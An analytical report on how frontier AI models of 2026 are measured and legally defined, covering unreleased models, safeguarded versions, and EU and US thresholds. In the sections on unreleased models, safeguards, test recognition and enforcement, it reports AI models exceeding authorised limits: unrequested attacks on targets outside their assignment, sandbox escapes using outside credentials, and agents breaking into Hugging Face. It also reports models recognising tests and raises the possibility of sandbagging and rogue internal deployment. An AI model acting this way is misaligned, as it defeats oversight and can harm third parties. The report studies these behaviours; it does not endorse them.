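On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and fix software security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, and that US export controls interrupted access to the next version, Mythos 5.

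A few outsiders tested Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company with early access to several new models, called them "a step-change in capability" in an assessment quoted by The Decoder, but the company sells protection against the attacks it was describing. Researchers without an invitation could not run their own benchmarks. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not published an official index score for the model, so other people had estimated one. Willison reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which was also hard to check at first because publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers.

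Outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. None of the rankings in the previous section has a score for the model. The decision is not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the models on sale, because the reported problem was its behaviour.

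Outsiders could check OpenAI's mathematics results but not the model that produced them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

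A collection of successful proofs does not give a success rate, however. The 722 results would be 72% of 1,000 attempts but less than 1% of 100,000. Willison (2026) made a similar complaint in August, when OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra without saying how many other problems it had tried. A fair comparison on the same problems is also no longer possible, since rival models can now find the published solutions.

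A fixed set of problems makes better evidence. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes running another internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems from leading mathematicians. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six correct solutions and then withdrew one. Other companies had the same week to try the same unpublished problems, so their results could be compared with OpenAI's five out of ten.

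### How long models stay internal

Too few dates are public to establish how long companies usually use a model internally before releasing it, but the known cases suggest at least one to three months. An internal version of Astra had produced its ten mathematics results by 1 August, 33 days before OpenAI began releasing the model. Part of that delay was deliberate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities.

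Anthropic's recent models give another estimate of the delay between training and release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a model codenamed Model 3 finished training in August or September. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies Claude Mythos 5.2 as a version of that model. Anthropic released it on 9 November, 40 to 100 days after training ended. By then the company had finished training Model 4. Employees may use a model before its training ends, so the delay between first internal use and release could be longer.

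Some models never reach the public. Mythos Preview did not go on general sale. The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, two months after the Preview was announced. METR also found a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released.

These delays are long enough to affect which company is ahead. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 40 to 100 days of progress amounts to about 1.5 to 4 points. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only 2 points in September, so the companies' best internal models could easily have been in the opposite order.

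Counting unreleased models also changes the measured pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos could explain the results for public models alone, while the internal models show a lasting acceleration. That may be right, but 1.7 is well within METR's interval, so the difference between the two estimates is only weak evidence for it.

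Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Outside testing before release also depends on the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models, which METR could test without the companies' help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.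 The report assessed the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, and it did not rank the models.

### One model, two levels of ability

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has classifiers, programs that detect and block risky requests. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has done this for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

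When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead. That model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Fable 5.2 score on a hacking benchmark would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

The table shows results that Anthropic published for its own models. CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. A dash means Anthropic's table has no such score.

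| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | 75.3% | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench (hacking) | – | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery | – | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Protein design | – | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

Terminal-Bench-Science is the only test with scores for both versions of the 5.2 model, and the safeguards lowered the score by 0.7 points. The gap is probably much larger on the hacking and biology tests, where Fable blocks many more requests.

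Restricted access is not a reliable sign that a model is the most capable. Opus 5.5 is on general sale and Mythos 5.1 is not, but in Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests that have scores for both. The table also lists a score of 61% on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but that score cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead because, according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

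A developer can also change a model's score by adjusting its safeguards, such as the classifiers that block requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. If a benchmark contains requests that the old classifiers blocked and the new ones allow, part of any improvement in the score comes from the change in classifiers.

GPT-6 Astra's capabilities also vary by user. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also trained Astra so that its behaviour can be adjusted for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so two customers may get different performance from the same model.

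The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe what the underlying model can do, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do.

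### Which version should count?

A ranking for customers should use the version they can buy, with its safeguards on. Someone tracking technical progress needs results with the safeguards off, because stricter classifiers could otherwise make a stronger model look weaker. Rankings could serve both groups by publishing two scores, as ARC Prize does for its two harnesses, but independent testers would need the developer's permission to test the model without safeguards.

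For a law about dangerous abilities, the unsafeguarded version of a model is usually the better one to count. Users may find ways around the safeguards, thieves could copy the parameters, and a company's own staff may use the model without the restrictions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing. A law that covered only products on sale would miss that risk, whereas California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report on risks from internal use. Safeguards should still affect which precautions the law demands, since good ones reduce the danger to the public.

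A similar question arises under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

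Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, which it describes as doubling the pace of progress. It estimated that the pace had increased 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Zvi objects that this estimate cannot rule out a doubling, and that 32 of 100 recalculations came to 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

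Zvi also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below the threshold, since METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. The difference between the versions is thin evidence for this, because developers change models before release for many reasons. But it shows that a verdict on the released version may not apply to the version a company's researchers have been using.

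### Models that recognise a test

Even testers with full access can get misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may detect the test because, for example, the scenario is contrived or resembles tests described in its training data. It may then follow rules it would break elsewhere.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study models' awareness of being tested in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rates could be higher, because these percentages include only awareness that the model put into words. The study also found that awareness of a test made models less likely to act covertly.

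More recent models show the same problem. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), where most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of the improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 recognising the test. That does not seem to be the main explanation, because Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested less often and had almost the same rate, 3.3%.

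Evaluation awareness matters much less for scores that measure capability. A model cannot solve a difficult mathematics problem just because it knows the problem is a test. However, a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular concern in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score may lead to restrictions. A model could also recognise a benchmark and look up the answers, as some agents did in Kapoor and colleagues' study.

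The AI Security Institute's result for Astra depends on both what the model can do and how it behaves. Astra completed the simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, which is strong evidence that it could do so under those conditions. The result is much weaker evidence of how often Astra would attempt the attack on real targets, because a model that recognises a simulation might hold back or might treat the attack as harmless.

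## How does European law decide which models are the most advanced?

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines these by comparison with the most advanced models, but neither the Act nor the European Commission, which enforces these rules, has settled how to compare them. The clearest test is a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but the models that meet it are not the same set as the most advanced models.

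Every provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyber attacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these extra duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

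### The definition and the presumption

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

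European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its provider has to prove otherwise. The law does not presume that models below the threshold lack these capabilities. A model that matches the most advanced models counts as having high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took to train.

In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission links systemic risk to the state-of-the-art models "at any given point in time", which implies that a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear. But its training compute never falls, so it can still exceed the compute threshold after it stops meeting the definition.

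The threshold was a late addition to the law. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers first wrote rules for particular uses of AI systems, whatever the technology behind them, and added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. CERRE criticises the law's reliance on a single quantity as a significant departure from that technology-neutral approach.

### Notification and rebuttal

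Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). When notifying, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

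The timing makes such an argument hard to make. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. At that point there is no model to test, so the provider would have to forecast the model's abilities, which is much harder than forecasting its compute.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model itself, even if the provider never reported it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

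The European Commission must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But the annex gives the criteria no weights, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model.

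A designation can also rest on how widely people use a model. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introduction, a model can pose systemic risk because of its reach in the European market, even if it lacks high-impact capabilities. Under Annex XIII of the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could therefore be classified as having systemic risk even if it is far behind the frontier.

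Under Article 52, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The article describes no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the category because of its compute and has since fallen behind.

### Three invented models

Suppose three companies release models in the EU in late 2026. The table gives each model an invented score on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September.

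| Invented model | Compute that counts | Epoch score | Above the threshold? | Matches the most advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, large but trained with dated methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 140 | yes | no |
| Birch, trained very efficiently | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 167 | no | yes, on this index |
| Cedar, distilled from a leading model | 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 162 | no | depends on the margin allowed |

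Alder's provider has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties unless it can prove that Alder is weak. Low scores are poor evidence of weakness, because anyone can get them by testing a model badly. The provider may also be advertising Alder as a frontier model, which would make its argument awkward, so it might find complying easier than proving its case.

Birch's capabilities place it in the category, so its provider must notify the Commission. But the provider could in good faith fail to do so, because the law does not specify which result counts if Birch ties for first place on Epoch AI's index and comes sixth on another. Such a conflict is quite likely, since Vals AI and Artificial Analysis rank GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in opposite orders. Without a notification, the Commission would have to discover Birch and assess it.

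Birch is a realistic example. Pre-training DeepSeek's R1 took roughly a third of the computation set as the threshold, and California's advisers counted it as a frontier model in 2025.

Cedar is the hardest case. Its provider does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. Under the guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge summarises them, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model, so Cedar has the ordinary duties. Whether it also has the extra duties depends on whether a model "matches" the leader when it is 5 points behind, or about four months at the recent pace of progress.

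The Commission could avoid that question by designating Cedar for its reach. Small models are cheap to run, so Cedar might well have more users than the model it learned from.

### What "the most advanced" leaves open

If Article 3(64) were read literally and applied using a single index, it would cover very few models. On Epoch AI's September figures, GPT-6 Astra would qualify and Claude Fable 5.1, 2 points behind at 165, would not, although that gap is too small to show which model is better. On Artificial Analysis' index that month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra, with 53, would not have qualified.

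That reading is probably too strict. The Act refers to the most advanced "models", and the plural suggests a leading group. But it does not specify how large the group is or how far behind a member may be. A 12-month allowance like the Frontier Model Forum's would set the threshold at 153.5 on Epoch AI's index in early December 2026. Birch and Cedar would both be well above it.

It is also unclear which capabilities have to match. An average would leave out a model that equalled the leaders only at hacking.

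It is also unclear whether unreleased models count in the comparison. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the comparison excludes them too, a company's best internal model does not raise the standard that others have to match.

*EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission gave some indicative criteria for determining systemic risk in the guidelines but chose not to give an exhaustive list or a methodology.

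### Proposals for measuring capability

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) published six studies by outside experts in October 2025. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a chosen reference model.

They suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test academic knowledge and reasoning, MATH level 5 consists of competition maths problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The other two are selections from SWE-bench Verified and from MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to find "Claudiness", sets each benchmark's weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with the first four benchmarks and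 more than 30 models.

In an invented example with four equally weighted tests, a model that scores 80%, 60%, 70% and 90% has a combined score of 75. If the reference model has 74, the new model has high-impact capabilities. To save work, Hobbhahn and colleagues would not require the remaining benchmarks for a model that does poorly on individual ones.

The method would cover Birch, which a compute threshold misses. It also takes little extra work, because developers run such benchmarks anyway. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a few numbers can summarise capability, citing research in which three components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results. Like the correlations behind Epoch AI's index, that figure is little help in deciding whether one strong model matches another.

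Which models qualify depends mostly on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to measure models but don't settle how advanced a model has to be. They use GPT-4o, from 2024, as an illustration and leave the enforcement authority to choose the reference on legal, policy and risk grounds. If it chose GPT-4o, even Alder would very probably qualify, since its score of 140 is above that of the later GPT-4.5. Cedar would fail if the reference were GPT-6 Astra.

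The suggested benchmarks have also become outdated. By September 2026, GPQA Diamond was saturated and OpenAI had stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this problem and recommended updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the threshold every six months, possibly with some private tests. They also proposed safeguards against companies deliberately lowering their models' scores. These safeguards matter because a low score would spare a company the extra duties.

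Another of the studies concerns an earlier step, whether a model is general-purpose at all. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, base the answer on abilities instead of compute. The abstract of a related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four areas:

- attention and scanning
- comprehension and composition
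- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) measures a model's ability in each area, and the framework combines the results into one measure of generality. That measure could help exclude a large model that does only one thing, but it would not show which general-purpose models are the most advanced.

The JRC's editors stress that the studies express their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues left open whether their method would count as an appropriate technical tool under Article 51. The Commission does not appear to have adopted either method.

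### Moving the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without the full legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

The Commission does not seem to have used this power. Its online copy of Article 51 still showed 10^25 in late November 2026. That copy gives the law as of 27 July, but there is no sign of a delegated act since then. Lawmakers amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

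Neither raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP nor lowering it to 10^24 would make it match the definition. Raising it would exclude Alder and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Birch and Cedar would still be below it. Lowering it would include Birch and Cedar, along with a great many models that nobody considers advanced.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

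Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. This delay covers Llama 3.1 405B, which will be three years old by then, but not GPT-5, which came out five days after the cut-off.

The Brussels Times reported that the scientific panel has 60 members and had met by the time enforcement began. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. Its alerts could matter most for models like Birch, whose providers may not realise they have to notify anyone.

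So far the Commission has mainly gathered information. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security, and by 11 October it was reviewing the replies. It did not name the companies, and a request does not show that a company broke the law.

The Commission then took up a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the website Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This was probably not a formal investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that the Commission had sent both companies more questions three days earlier. Henna Virkkunen,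 the commissioner responsible, said investigations were possible but information requests always came first.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Euronews also asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Virkkunen has said that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle, but the exclusion for research before release could give a company grounds to disagree, at least for a model it never puts on the market.

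The tools for measuring models are still in development. A European Parliament briefing updated on 21 October noted that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice in the meantime. In November, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that the AI Office had chosen a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop evaluation tools and test models for cyber risks. Such tests could help the Commission judge whether a model is dangerous in that field, but they would not show which models are the most advanced overall.

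Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on Article 52 did not link to a list in late October 2026, and in late November there was still no sign of one or of any designation. A list may exist somewhere less prominent, but for now outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model such as Mistral Large 4 is in the category.

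## How do American laws decide which models are frontier models?

The United States defines frontier models in two ways. California, New York and Illinois count a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead uses a classified test of hacking ability. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

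### From a rescinded order to three state laws

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced 10^26 training operations as a threshold for reporting to the federal government. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Trump had already rescinded the order on 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

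State lawmakers kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, added a cost test. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

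California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. The definition has no cost test. To count as a foundation model, a model must be designed for general output, which probably excludes specialised models of any size.

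New York adopted almost the same definition in March 2026, when it amended its RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same basic template. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put the threshold into federal law.

| Law | Frontier model | Large developer | Takes effect | First review of the definitions |
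|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | over 10^26 operations | revenue over $500 million | January 2026 | by January 2027 |
| RAISE Act as first signed (New York) | over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | over $100 million spent on training frontier models | 90 days after signing (March 2026), replaced the same month | – |
| RAISE Act as amended | over 10^26 operations | revenue over $500 million | January 2027 | from January 2028 |
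| SB 315 (Illinois) | over 10^26 operations | revenue over $500 million | January 2027, many duties from 2028 | by January 2029 |

Shared wording makes compliance easier for companies, but the fact that three states copied the same threshold doesn't show that it is the right one. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. It also cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 will by 2030.

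The higher threshold excludes many models that European law covers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the European threshold but well below the American one. The state laws would not cover Alder, Birch or Cedar, the invented models used to test the European rules. Birch, which tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, would need more than 12 times as much compute to be covered.

### The $500 million revenue test

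A developer's revenue determines most of its legal duties, but not whether its model is a frontier model. In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report serious safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large frontier developer, defined as one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from its own use of its models.

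A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to include a risk assessment. A company with revenue of $5 billion that trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP has none of these duties, even if its model is better at everything.

Revenue also determines which developers the states can fine. California can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only on large frontier developers. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also only for large developers. A smaller frontier developer that never published its transparency report would break the law but does not seem to face a fine under these provisions.

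Lawmakers raised the revenue limit in California's test from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The higher limit spares more companies the cost of compliance, but a model's ability to help with an attack does not depend on its owner's revenue. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, however quickly it is growing.

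Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model is probably not one either, in New York or California, because both states count only the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, lacks this limit. If the enacted law has the same wording, Illinois would have slightly more room to treat such a company as a frontier developer.

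### What New York removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the changes. Of the deletions, one widened the range of models that count as frontier models and another narrowed it.

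The first was the requirement that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million. Removing it brought more models under the law. At the 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so any model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would have been exempt. The exemption would also have grown as computing became cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026.

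The second deletion removed some models from the law's coverage. Alston & Bird explain that the original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At the same prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The original law would therefore have covered a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the current law does not. Neither version would have covered Cedar, because training it would have cost only about $1.4 million.

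Losing the distillation rule probably matters more, since distillation is one of the main ways to get a highly capable model with little compute. But the rule would have been hard to enforce. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Assembly, defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its smaller model was not similar enough, and outsiders can rarely prove which model's outputs a company trained on.

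The amendments also removed the requirement for yearly independent audits and a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has since brought audits back, starting in 2028. Audits can help check whether a large developer follows the rules, but they do little to catch one that wrongly claims to be below the compute threshold, because it would never have to hire an auditor.

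California and New York define frontier models by training compute but do not routinely collect that figure. Neither law requires developers to publish or report it, although New York's regulator could ask for it through its rulemaking power. The RAISE bill as introduced would have required large developers to tell the attorney general how much they had spent on training compute. The EU requires providers to give the Commission an estimate of the compute itself.

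### Models that stay inside the company

The state definitions refer to training, so a model does not have to be on sale to count. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. This avoids the uncertainty in the European rules about models used only for research.

However, the public learns little about a model that is only used internally. A developer must publish the transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Until then, a large developer must cover internal use in its published framework and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records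 law.

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders don't know whether its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, but if it did, the model is still a frontier model in California. OpenAI would have to give the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using it internally, but would not have to publish a transparency report on it. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but members of Project Glasswing used it to find flaws in their software, which looks like deployment. If that model was also above the threshold, Anthropic would probably need to publish a transparency report. Its model card could serve as the report, because the law accepts a model card that contains the required information.

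New York's bill, as introduced, counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except where the use was reasonably necessary for training, evaluation or legal compliance. So a company would have needed to publish a safety protocol before its staff could use a new model for ordinary work. The amended act uses California's narrower definition of "deploy" and requires the same confidential summaries.

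### Who can change the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether and how to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law's purpose is therefore close to that of Europe's definition, but it uses a fixed number.

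The department can only make recommendations, and changing the number would take a new law. California lawmakers had considered more flexible options: SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final version is more predictable for companies but slower to update than the European system, in which the Commission can change the threshold itself.

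The department has to consider several criteria for a good definition, and it is hard to meet them all at once. Developers should be able to work out in advance whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Training compute is easy for developers to predict but hard for outsiders to verify, while benchmark scores are easy to verify but hard to predict.

The law also requires the department to align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The department could easily match a threshold of 10^26 in a federal act, but it could not match the threshold used under Executive Order 14409, because that threshold is secret.

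Starting in January 2028, New York's regulator must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the law. The engrossed Illinois bill requires a similar report by January 2029. If the states act on their recommendations at different times, their definitions of a frontier model may not stay identical for long.

### A classified test of hacking ability

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which does not mention training compute, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with other officials.

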